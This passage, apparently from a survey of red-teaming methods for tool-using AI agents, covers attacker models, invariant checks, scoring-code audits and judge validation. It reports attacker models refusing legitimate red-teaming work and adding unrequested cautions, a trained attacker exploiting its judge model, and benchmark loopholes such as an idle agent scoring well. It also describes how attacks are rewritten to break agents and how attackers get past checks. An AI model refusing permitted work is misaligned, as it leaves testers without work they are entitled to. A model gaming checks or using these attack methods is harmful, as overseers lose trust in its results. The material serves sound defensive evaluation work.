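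The agents in the main contests had no tools, and the scorer looked for a forbidden answer in their written output, such as an approval that the attacker had no right to. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from feedback with agents that use tools. Their attacker rewrites a whole test case, meaning the user's request and any emails or files the agent will read, and gets three tries at each case that the agent initially refused. With DeepSeek-R1 as attacker and an agent running on GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded in 34.2% of these cases when the three rewrites were independent, 37.8% when the attacker was shown its earlier versions, and 45.6% when it was also shown what the agent had done in response.

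### Training an attacker

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and is slow and expensive to run thousands of times, so Zhou and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to do the same job. They first trained it to imitate 1,950 of R1's successful attacks, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and a smaller reward for staying faithful to the original test case. Without the second reward, the model could score well by making a difficult test easier.

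Before training, the small model succeeded on 25.9% of the cases that the GPT-5-mini agent had refused. Imitating a stronger attacker raised this to 48.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.7%. Averaged over five agent settings, reinforcement learning added 3.1 percentage points, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from imitation.

The trained attacker slightly outperformed R1 with its ordinary prompt, except on agents whose tools had never appeared in the attacker's training. Even against those agents, it did much better than it had before training. A bank's agent, with its own payment and verification tools, would probably be one of them.

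These rates leave out the cases that succeeded without any rewriting. Zhou and colleagues also report a rate over all cases, and the two rates imply that the GPT-5-mini agent acted unsafely in about half the original test cases. As in the airline scenarios, plain requests exposed many failures. The agents ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have made them easier to break. A judge model decided which cases counted as successes, and human labels agreed with it in 94 of 100 sampled cases.

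### The choice of attacker model

An agent's measured security depends on which model attacks it. These are the success rates from the main contests that Jain and colleagues ran, with 105 contests in each cell:

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

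A company that tested a Gemini-based agent using GPT-5.4 as the attacker would report an attack success rate of 6.7%, less than a third of the rate with Gemini as the attacker. CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o in the airline scenarios also ranged from 42.5% to 70% depending on which model held the conversation, even though the same model did the planning each time.

An attacker's success depends partly on its general ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs with two jailbreak techniques and found that attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap in ability between attacker and target changed. The attacker's prompts and software matter too. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every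 entry used the same open-weight model, and the best attacker program's success rate was still 23 percentage points higher than the worst's.

A capable model can also be reluctant to attack. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test by Humanbound, a company that develops a red-teaming tool, comparing OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as attackers. Both attacked the same customer-support bot, which ran on the much older gpt-4o-mini and could look up orders and issue refunds. Each attacker completed two runs of 97 conversations, with up to eight turns per conversation. DeepSeek obtained false refunds in 41 and 50 conversations, and gpt-6-luna in 7 and 10. Humanbound counted a false refund whenever the tool log showed a refund call for an order that did not exist, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge model. The count could include refunds of zero dollars, and Humanbound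 listed those of a dollar or more separately.

The OpenAI model sometimes refused to play the attacker. At least one of its messages ended in a refusal in 48 of the 97 conversations in the first run and in 34 in the second. DeepSeek produced one such message across both runs. The OpenAI model also added lines to its attacks telling the bot not to issue a refund unless it had confirmed the details.

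Outright refusals can't explain the whole gap. Even if all seven of the OpenAI model's successes in the first run came from the 49 conversations without a counted refusal, its success rate in those would be only 14%, against DeepSeek's 42%. The OpenAI model's cautious style may account for some of the rest, but Humanbound hasn't tested this. The result comes from a vendor, concerns one simple bot, and may reflect differences between the two hosting services that ran DeepSeek. Still, it shows how an operator could think an agent had resisted attacks when the attacker was reluctant to make them. Counting the attacker's refusals, as Humanbound did, would help catch this mistake.

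The same problem can arise when a model plans the test. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, from the security company Dreadnode, an operator describes a goal in plain language, and an orchestrating agent selects the attacks, runs them and has the results scored. Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that this agent sometimes refused legitimate work because its model judged the operator's goal harmful. Highly aligned models declined to generate attacks in sensitive areas such as self-harm, which red teams particularly need to test.

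For its three-hour run against Llama Scout, Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model less likely to refuse, as both attacker and judge. This solves the problem of refusals but weakens the scoring, because the same error about what counts as success may affect both the attacks and the judging.

The headline success rate of 85% is well above the share of attacks that fully succeeded. It equals 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks. Another 20 drew partial compliance, and 253 ended in refusals. The totals add up only if the findings include 152 of those refusals, apparently the 152 findings rated low in severity.

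### Many conversations, few ideas

Dreadnode's run made 7,727 attempts at 68 goals, or about 114 per goal. Repeated attempts made it more likely that a given weakness would show, but they did not test any other goals. The bank's supervisor scenario has the same limit, since another thousand runs might never produce the call about a second customer's balance.

SIRAJ tries to make its test cases varied before the attacks begin. A model reads the definition of an agent's tools and lists six specific harms they could cause within a risk category, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes five test cases for each harm, one at a time. The model gets the earlier cases as input and must make each new one differ in either the sequence of tool calls or the source of the danger, which can be a malicious user or something the agent reads.

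Zhou and colleagues measured each method's coverage by counting the distinct sequences of tool calls in 30 test cases. When a model wrote all 30 independently, the average was 15.6, so about half the cases repeated a sequence already in the set. Starting from the list of harms raised the average to 18.3, and showing the model its earlier cases raised it to 28.4.

Zhou and colleagues' other comparison is less informative, because most of SIRAJ's apparent fivefold advantage over an existing benchmark came from having more test cases. The benchmark averaged 5.8 distinct sequences, but it had only 429 cases to SIRAJ's 1,920. When they cut SIRAJ's set to 429 cases, its average fell to 6.6. Neither set could have scored much higher at that size, since 429 cases spread evenly over the 64 combinations of agent and risk category come to 6.7 per combination.

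These sequences were also predictions, and in successful attacks on the GPT-5-mini agent, 63.5% of them occurred in full. After the attacker's rewriting, 94% of sequences were still unique. This was a better outcome than in Perez and colleagues' 2022 work, where the trained attacker converged on a single question. The reward for staying faithful to the test case probably helped preserve variety.

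Even so, the sequence of tool calls is a rough way to tell attacks apart. The bank's agent has three tools and only a few sensible ways to combine them. A caller posing as a supervisor and a caller reading out a forged letter might both lead to the same early balance lookup, and the count would treat them as one attack. An agent with thirty tools has far more possible sequences, and one trick might produce many of them and be counted as many attacks.

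Counting successful messages has the opposite fault. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, using three times as many contests. But they removed only exact duplicates, so two messages that differed by a comma would have counted as two discoveries. There were no exact duplicates, so the pooled counts of 25, 30 and 53 are the numbers of contests won against each agent.

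As attacker, Opus succeeded at least once in 13 of the 21 scenarios, Gemini in nine and GPT-5.4 in three. Gemini and GPT-5.4 added two scenarios that Opus had missed, bringing the total to 15. In one of the two, a game merchant gave away goods to someone claiming authority over the game. Opus had failed in all five of its contests against Gemini in that scenario, but it won 10 of 15 in a follow-up experiment. A few more attempts with Opus might therefore have found the weakness without a second attacker.

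Jain and colleagues also compared the text of their attacks with six existing collections and found little similarity. This suggests their attacks differ from other people's, but it doesn't show how varied their own attacks are. They drew the sample from first-round messages, which almost never succeeded.

The effect of a fix may be a better guide to whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In two scenarios that relied on false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a third scenario, where the agent leaked a previous user's password, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. The 23 successes seem to exploit one weakness, and the leaks need a different fix.

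The choice of scenarios can also decide which model looks safer. Across all 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded least often against Opus. In larger follow-up runs of the password scenario, however, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with three for Gemini. In the scenario where an author's rebuttal contained invented review scores, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never against Opus. A bank choosing between these models would get opposite answers from the two scenarios, and averaging the results would hide that each model was weaker in a different one.

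Testing more scenarios need not be expensive. Humanbound's conversations cost between $0.0025 and $0.0036 each, according to Blanco, so 1,500 would cost about five dollars. SIRAJ's small attacker used roughly 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage) per test case against GPT-5-mini, compared with about 16,500 for R1, and each token costs less on a smaller model. Contests between frontier models are more expensive. Those run by Jain and colleagues averaged about 116,000 tokens and nearly seven minutes each, based on their figures, mainly because the attacker had to process its earlier attempts again. A team could use a cheap attacker to cover many scenarios and save the longer contests for those where a successful attack would do the most damage.

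## Studies of rule-based checks

Most deterministic checks on tool-using agents are of five kinds:

| Kind of check | Example for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Pattern in the output | Search each reply for 16 digits in a row, which could be a card number |
| Allowed arguments | Flag a payment call whose amount exceeds the customer's limit |
| Required order of calls | Flag a balance lookup that comes before a successful identity check |
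| Counter | Flag a fourth identity check if the policy allows three |
| Final state | Compare the database with a copy from before the conversation and flag any change the policy didn't permit |

The last kind, which tau-bench uses, needs access to the database as well as the trace. It catches a forbidden change no matter which calls produced it. Reading a balance doesn't change the database, so the bank would need the other checks to catch a leak. Deutsch also checks for technical faults, such as runtime errors and code that ends up in a voice call.

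### One invariant as a program

The bank's most important invariant is that the agent makes no account-data call before a successful identity check for that same account. In pseudocode:

```
verified = empty set

for each event in the trace, in time order:
    if the event is an identity-check result and it says "match":
        add the account named in the result to verified
    if the event is an account-data call:
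        if the call's account is not in verified:
            report a violation at this event

if there were no violations, report a pass
```

Here is the program at work on two short traces:

| Trace | Event | Accounts in "verified" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identity check on account 1041 returns "no match" | none | continue |
| A | Identity check on account 1041 returns "match" | 1041 | continue |
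| A | Balance lookup on account 1041 | 1041 | pass |
| B | Identity check on account 1041 returns "match" | 1041 | continue |
| B | Balance lookup on account 1041 | 1041 | continue |
| B | Balance lookup on account 2077 | 1041 | violation |

Trace B is the second-customer call that the human tester found earlier, which the bank's original rule passed.

Even a program this short involves decisions about policy. It takes the account number from the bank's result, because the agent could write anything in its own request. If the agent sends the identity check and the balance lookup together, the program reports a violation, since no result has come back yet. It also reports a violation if a customer verifies her identity on her current account and then asks about her savings, although most banks would allow that lookup. To avoid this false alarm, the program needs a list of which accounts belong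 to which customer.

### Correct programs that encode the wrong rule

In each of these cases, the code does what its author intended, but the condition it checks differs from the policy.

Rules that search for text patterns are especially prone to missed violations and false alarms. A voice agent that reads out a card number may produce the words "four, one, one", which a search for digits will miss. The rule's author can convert number words to digits and join consecutive replies, but then the rule will also flag harmless 16-digit payment references. Card numbers include a check digit, so testing for it would remove about nine in ten of those false alarms.

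Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested eight rules on a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written refund procedure. A script handles each case correctly, and a second program then introduces exactly one fault, so the correct verdict is always known. The test set has 100 clean traces and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The rules, which check things such as the order of calls, refund amounts and the customer's identity, caught every fault of four kinds and flagged no clean traces.

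The eight rules caught none of the other two kinds of failure. In one, the agent fetched the order a second time and never read the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply. Those 50 traces contained no wrong tool calls, and none of the rules checked what the reply claimed. A bank's agent that wrongly tells a customer she won't owe a late fee would pass for the same reason.

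Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that required the tools in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 cases of the skipped policy and raised no false alarms on the clean traces. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed. The clean traces couldn't have revealed this, because one script produced them all and always called the tools in the same order. Some of the 27 may have been real departures from the procedure. Even so, a team that tests its order rules only on scripted conversations will overestimate how well they work.

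### Audits of scoring code

Agent benchmarks are public, so outsiders can inspect their scoring programs, unlike a bank's. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, the scoring could be wrong about whether the agent had completed its task. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts to a passing score.

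The best-known finding from these studies is that an agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o on tau-bench's airline tasks. In 38% of those tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program counts the task as a success if the database hasn't changed. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while the GPT-4o agent scored about 35%. A few other tasks only required the reply to contain a particular piece of text, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database, which would be a serious data breach in a real deployment.

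An agent that does nothing would satisfy every hard invariant the bank has, and one that crashes at the start of each call would do nearly as well. A clean result therefore means little until the testers show that the same agent can serve honest customers. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying a safety grade by a weighted sum of task completion and recovery from tool errors. One match with a forbidden-action rule sets the safety grade, and so the whole score, to zero. An idle agent gets no credit for completion, but under the published formula it still gets full marks for recovery if no tool returns an error, which looks like an oversight.

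Some faults appear only after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because websites had changed their layout or addresses. The outdated checks rejected good work and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. For the bank, an outdated check would miss failures instead. If developers renamed the balance tool, the program that checks the invariant would find no account-data calls and pass every conversation.

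The example closest to red teaming is CVE-Bench, where agents attack web applications with known weaknesses. One of its checks looked for a certain command in the database log, but the command could appear there even if the database had not run it. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this fault inflated the attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points. They found a second fault after noticing that agents passed one check in every trial run. The agents could reach the target server directly, without going through the application they were supposed to attack.

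Later audits suggest that scoring programs are often too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's own scoring. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a separate 2026 audit by Zhu and others, in which 15.3% of 150 sampled failures on computer-use benchmarks were actually successes. That audit didn't examine passes, so it can't show whether false failures are more common than false passes.

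Wrong passes are likely to involve side effects. An agent might make the right payment but also overwrite the customer's address, and a check that reads only the payment record would miss the second change. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* also describes an experiment by Sun (2026), who made 110 harmful edits to correct final states from three benchmarks and reran the official scoring. The scoring rejected 100 of them, and the ten it missed were all collateral changes in one benchmark, ToolSandbox. The bank can avoid such misses by comparing the whole database and listing the permitted changes, although it then has to exclude harmless changes such as timestamps.

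### Rules and judges on the same traces

Several studies have scored the same agent runs with both rules and a judge model. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, gave agents 356 tasks in an isolated copy of an office, with a file system, a browser and simulated colleagues, some of them malicious. For each task, a script examined the final state for specific damage, such as a leaked document. GPT-4.1 also read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had behaved unsafely. These are the results for four of the seven models, all now superseded:

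| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the script | Judge says safe, script finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe disagreement between the judge and the scripts as rare, but the last column counts it in only one direction. The judge and the scripts gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same overall rate, so each must have flagged the same number of runs that the other passed. They therefore disagreed on about 30% of tasks, twice the reported figure. For o3-mini, their rates differ by 40 points, so they must have disagreed on at least 40% of tasks.

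The scripts check for damage, so they pass an agent that tried to leak a file and failed. They also pass an agent that couldn't log in and never reached the dangerous part of the task, which happened in 35% to 49% of tasks, according to the judge. The judge tended to miss small details in tasks involving credentials. Both methods probably undercounted unsafe behavior. In a sample of GPT-4o runs that reached the dangerous part, human experts rated 90% unsafe and the judge rated 45% unsafe. The scripts' rate for GPT-4o was 33%, though over a different set of runs.

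*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well rules and judge models could tell whether a web agent had completed its task. Experts labelled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. When the benchmarks' official rules marked a run as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with less than 70% for every judge model. But the rules identified only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful, while the best judge model by this measure identified 89.8%. In one case, a user asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city. The agent gave the right park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected the answer because it required the name alone.

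The strictness also distorted comparisons between models. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the rules gave GPT-4o a success rate of 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%. The experts gave them 42.3% and 33.3%, which reverses the order.

Rules do much better when they read the state of an application directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a judge model working from the agent's actions and screenshots matched them on 95. A screenshot may not show whether a setting was saved, but the application's data will. The developers had refined the checks before this comparison, so a team's first attempt would probably do worse.

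A rule and a judge can also agree often mostly by chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a coded check of whether an agent's answer is based on its tool results with a judge's verdict on whether the trace supports every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the rule accepted only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and two scorers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09.

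*AgentLTL* suggests the difference arises because the judge treats the rule's condition as necessary but not sufficient. Its own figures contradict this and indicate that the two scorers mostly measured different things. The figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so the rule rejected roughly three in five of the answers the judge accepted.

Running a rule-based check alongside a judge model can reveal that an attacker has learned to exploit one of them rather than become better at causing violations. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke policy violations in tool-using agents, with a judge supplying part of the reward. For one policy, against changing a record without the user's confirmation, the number of violations the judge counted rose from 133 to 302 during training. A rule that looked for such changes in the traces confirmed none of them. The rule may have missed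 some real violations, but the judge was clearly unreliable. On 207 cases across four policies, it flagged 77% as violations, while human labellers flagged 20%.

The benefit of adding rules to a judge model depends on the model. Mohammadi also ran a small open-weight model on his 400 traces, with instructions to check each step. The model caught 257 of the 300 faults and flagged no clean traces. The eight rules had caught 200, and the two methods together would have caught 259. The remaining 41 were all invented promises, so combining the methods did almost nothing for the hardest kind of fault. These were single artificial faults in short traces, though. The judge might do worse on long conversations with a skilled attacker, while the rules would still catch the same four kinds of fault.

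### Missing records

Every result above assumes that the trace is complete. If the agent's software fails to record a balance lookup, the program that checks the invariant will pass the conversation, and nothing in its output will suggest a problem. If the software fails to record an identity check, the program will raise a false alarm, which an analyst will at least investigate.

Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting evidence from the agent's trace, logs kept by the services it calls, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. Their 125 forbidden-action rules run on tool calls or service logs. A plain judge model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found. The sample is small, and the comparison can't count violations that the full system missed, because its findings served as the standard.

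The bank could similarly compare the lookups in its database log with those in the trace. When they don't match, the check should report an inconclusive result, because recording a pass would hide the conversations that need attention.

### Generating the checks, and testing them

Rules take little compute to run, so most of the effort goes into writing them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for 80 starting tasks, and say that a robust script often took several rounds of revision after they saw what agents did. The scoring programs that *Veritas* (2026) audited for 82 tasks totaled about 43,000 lines of code, or more than 500 per task. Checks for a bank would be shorter, since one invariant applies to every conversation, but each new tool may need its own invariant.

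*Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Amazon's cloud division that uses a language model to write harmful tasks, and a grading function for each, from descriptions of an agent's tools. The system produced 71 tasks from a collection of 174 tools. Each grading function tests whether the agent called all the required tools and whether it called them in the right order. A judge model then decides from the final reply whether the agent completed the task, so only part of the grading is deterministic.

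A second model attacks the agent and rewrites its request after each failure. This raised the average harm score of an agent running on GPT-4o from 0.02 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A run can earn partial credit, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of attacks succeeded, although the paper sometimes calls these scores success rates.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the increase. First, some of it may come from the attacking model learning what the grading function rewards. The model receives that function and the latest score before each rewrite, and in the published example its new request names the exact tools to call. Second, the tools are stand-ins. In the template for making them, a tool returns a success message whenever it receives the required arguments, so there is no database whose final state a check could examine. Third, the same model writes both the task and its grader,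 so it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their grading functions can make errors in both directions, for instance when an agent reaches the harmful result by a different route. They leave validating the functions on harmless examples to future work, so the error rates are not yet known.

*Gaia2* (2026) does this kind of testing by altering a correct sequence of actions, sometimes in ways that should leave it valid and sometimes in ways that should not, and confirming that the scoring program distinguishes between the two. Mohammadi's single faults work the same way. For the bank's invariant, a test set might include a normal call, a call with the identity check removed, one with the account number changed, and one where the customer asks about her own savings. Running this set before every test would also catch the renamed tool, because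 a trace that should fail would start passing.

A language model can help search for errors in the checks, as long as someone confirms what it reports. *Veritas* has a model read each scoring program and list suspected defects. Of 715 reports that pointed to real code, only 158 survived an independent attempt to refute them. *Veritas* counts a defect as confirmed only after running an example that makes the real program give the wrong verdict. One scoring program tested an analysis script by searching its text for five patterns, and a single line of code that never ran satisfied all five.

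These methods test a team's existing rules against violations the team has thought of. The bank's original rule would probably have passed this kind of test, because an author who hadn't thought of the second-customer call would have no reason to write a trace of one.

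## Studies of how far judge models can be trusted

A coded rule can't detect when the bank's agent presses a customer to pay a debt she has said she can't pay, so the bank depends on a judge model for violations like this.

### Building a judge

The builder of a judge must first decide how much of the trace to show it. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the judge receives the user's request, the visible interaction, the arguments of each tool call and a description of the risk. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning or the label for the trace's experimental condition. The bank could similarly withhold the version label when it retests a repaired agent, in case the judge grades the new version more leniently. The judge also needs the results of tool calls. For example, it needs the account record to check an agent's claim that a customer's payment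 is due tonight.

The rubric works best as a list of yes-or-no questions, each about one thing the agent might have done. For every "yes", the judge quotes the line that supports it. The judge should also have the option to answer "can't tell".

A final rule turns the answers into a verdict. The bank might fail a conversation on any "yes". Alternatively, the judge can give a score, and the team can set a threshold. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, had judges score traces from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe or actual harm) and counted 3 or more as a violation. A threshold of 2 would catch at least as many violations but raise more false alarms. A judge can also give different answers on different runs, so *AgentLTL* ran its judge five times on each answer and took the majority verdict. A majority vote reduces random variation but does not correct an error the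 judge makes every time.

### One conversation, two rubrics

Suppose a customer with an overdue credit card tells the bank's agent that she can't pay until her wages arrive on Friday. The agent replies that most people prefer to settle tonight, "before things get more complicated", and asks for a payment. She refuses again. The agent says it understands, then suggests taking half of it now.

A vague rubric might contain one question: did the agent put inappropriate pressure on the customer? A judge could defend either answer. The agent stayed polite and offered a smaller amount, which might be help or persistence. A precise rubric divides the question up:

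| Question | Answer | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ask for payment again after the customer refused? | Yes | "We could take half of it now" |
| Did the agent suggest a consequence that the policy doesn't list? | Yes | "before things get more complicated" |
| Did the agent state a deadline that differs from the account record? | No | |
| Did the agent criticise the customer for owing money? | No | |

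For the first question, whoever is responsible for the bank's policy has to decide whether offering to take a smaller sum counts as asking again, and then put the answer in the rubric. No list will include every form of pressure, so a fifth question could cover any other form, and a "yes" would send the conversation to a human reviewer.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on wording that seems unimportant. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm the same way. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. The average harmful rates were similar, at 10.7% and 13.6%. But DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts.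 Prompts that gave the judge the same role and had the same structure, differing only in phrasing, produced rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart.

Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The prompts all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which doesn't settle whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts. Phrasing therefore seems to matter most where the rubric is vague about what counts, as in the question about pressure. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

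Parloa revises its judges' instructions during an engagement. A team that does this should re-score its old traces with the final instructions before comparing an agent's failure rates from before and after a fix. Otherwise a change in the judge's instructions could look like an improvement in the agent.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, at least two people familiar with the policy each label the same sample of traces, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 traces this way. They had exactly the same information as the judge, including its instructions and a list of database changes, so any disagreement was about how to read the evidence. The bank might also give a second group of reviewers the complete logs, to find out whether the judge gets enough information to reach correct verdicts.

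The simplest measure is the share of traces on which judge and people agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts this share for chance agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agreed, and P_e is the share expected if each labelled at random at their own overall rate. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

Imagine that the bank's staff label 400 conversations, none with more than one violation, and compare the results with the judge's verdicts:

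| Type of violation | Violations found by staff | Caught by the judge | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | 12 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Promise of a refund that doesn't exist | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Pressure to pay | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 7 | 6 |

The judge and the staff agree on 387 of the 400 conversations, so P_o = 0.9675. The staff mark 7.5% as violations and the judge 7.25%. That gives P_e = 0.075 × 0.0725 + 0.925 × 0.9275 ≈ 0.863, and κ ≈ 0.76.

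The judge missed six of the ten cases of pressure, even though its overall agreement of 97% and kappa of 0.76 would satisfy many teams. Most of the agreement comes from the 370 clean conversations, and good results on the other two types keep kappa high, so only the breakdown by type shows which rubric needs work. Ten cases are also too few to measure sensitivity well. With four caught, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the bank should have its simulated attacker generate more conversations of this type.

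### Rare violations and missing verdicts

Wang and Gao's experiment shows the same problem with real judges. They tested five judges on 5,219 traces from four collections. The largest collection, MCPHunt, tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one service into another, and 797 of its 3,615 traces were violations. A judge that passed every MCPHunt trace would have been right on 78% of them.

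On MCPHunt, GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, was right 84.1% of the time but caught only 31.2% of violations. JEV, a model that returns fixed-form answers with probabilities and no explanation, was right 80.2% of the time and caught 69.1% of violations. About 45% of JEV's flags were false alarms, compared with 20% of GLM-5.2's. A team that plans to check every flag by hand would do better with JEV, despite its lower overall accuracy. Accuracy would be even less informative in a test of a well-built agent, because violations will usually be rarer than they were here.

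Accuracy can also leave out traces for which the judge gave no valid verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 98.7% on ATBench500, which contains 250 violations and 250 clean traces, but it gave valid verdicts for only 151 of the 500 traces. Wang and Gao's results imply that 16 of those 151 were violations, so the judge gave no valid verdict on the other 234 violations. Perhaps the model refused to discuss them, or a filter at the hosting service intervened.

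*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes traces with unresolved judgments from its violation rate and tracks their number. Excluding them is harmless if they resemble the rest, but DeepSeek's unresolved traces clearly didn't. The bank should have a person read any conversation that the judge couldn't score.

### A second model's opinion

Some teams check a judge with another model, which is cheaper than asking people. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) test agents with indirect prompt injections placed in workplace services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and judged the results, so it might have favoured its own work. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rejudge the traces of 178 attempts from a run in which Haiku was also the agent.

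The two judges agreed on whether an attack had caused harm in 92.1% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.842. They disagreed on 14 attempts. GPT-5.4 alone found harm in 11 of these, and Haiku alone found harm in the other three. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku did not inflate the success rate by judging its own attacks, which is a fair conclusion for this sample.

The result also suggests that Haiku was too lenient. If GPT-5.4 was right about all 11, Haiku missed 11 of 100 harmful attempts. GPT-5.4 classed all 11 as partial successes, so the disagreement may be about where partial success begins.

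The agreement between the two models doesn't show that either would agree with people. Nobody labelled the 178 attempts by hand, and both models could have misread the same trace in the same way. The task was also easier than many that a bank would set. Each scenario names a concrete sign of success, such as an email sent to a particular address, and about half the attempts were harmful, so a scarcity of harmful cases didn't distort the agreement.

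*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated test of agents under pressure from a simulated user, checked its model judges against one another and against human labels. Agreement rates among the four judges were mostly above 85%. But when students with a background in AI labelled 160 traces, the GPT-5.4 judge matched their individual labels only 78.1% of the time, so a team that checked only agreement between models would have been too confident in the judge.

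### What a panel changes

A panel of judges can overrule one member's mistake. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges from different developers to confirm failures by Llama 3.1 8B, a deliberately weak target. When the judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini decided. The 45 starting prompts covered reasoning, following instructions, and use of mock tools. An attacker model rewrote each prompt until the panel confirmed a failure, up to a limit of five rewrites. The panel eventually confirmed a failure for every prompt.

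The judges split on seven prompts, five of them in the instruction-following category. They cast seven pass votes on these prompts, so each time one judge must have voted pass and the other two fail. GPT-4o-mini sided with the majority every time, so a simple majority vote would have given the same results. The panel did improve on a single judge, since Llama 3.3 70B alone would have missed one of these failures and each of the other two would have missed three.

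The three judges agreed in 80% to 87% of cases, but kappa was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.11. These percentages are consistent with a pilot's 30 prompts rather than all 45. Khandelwal explains that failures made up 90% to 97% of the votes, so the judges would have agreed very often by chance. The design probably caused this imbalance, because the attacker kept trying until the panel confirmed a failure. The data therefore contain no final case in which the judges agreed that the target had behaved well. They can show the panel catching failures that one judge would have missed, but not whether it prevents false alarms. No independent human raters checked the verdicts.

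Panels of judge models help less when their members make the same mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that five attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four specialised safety judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% when the other three were all wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. For some requests, the judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong.

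The paper's title overstates the case, though. Another judge had flagged every response as harmful before people labelled it, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The experiment therefore measures accuracy on difficult cases and can't show how many violations that judge missed. The panel members were also small, older models trained for content moderation, so newer general-purpose judges may do better.

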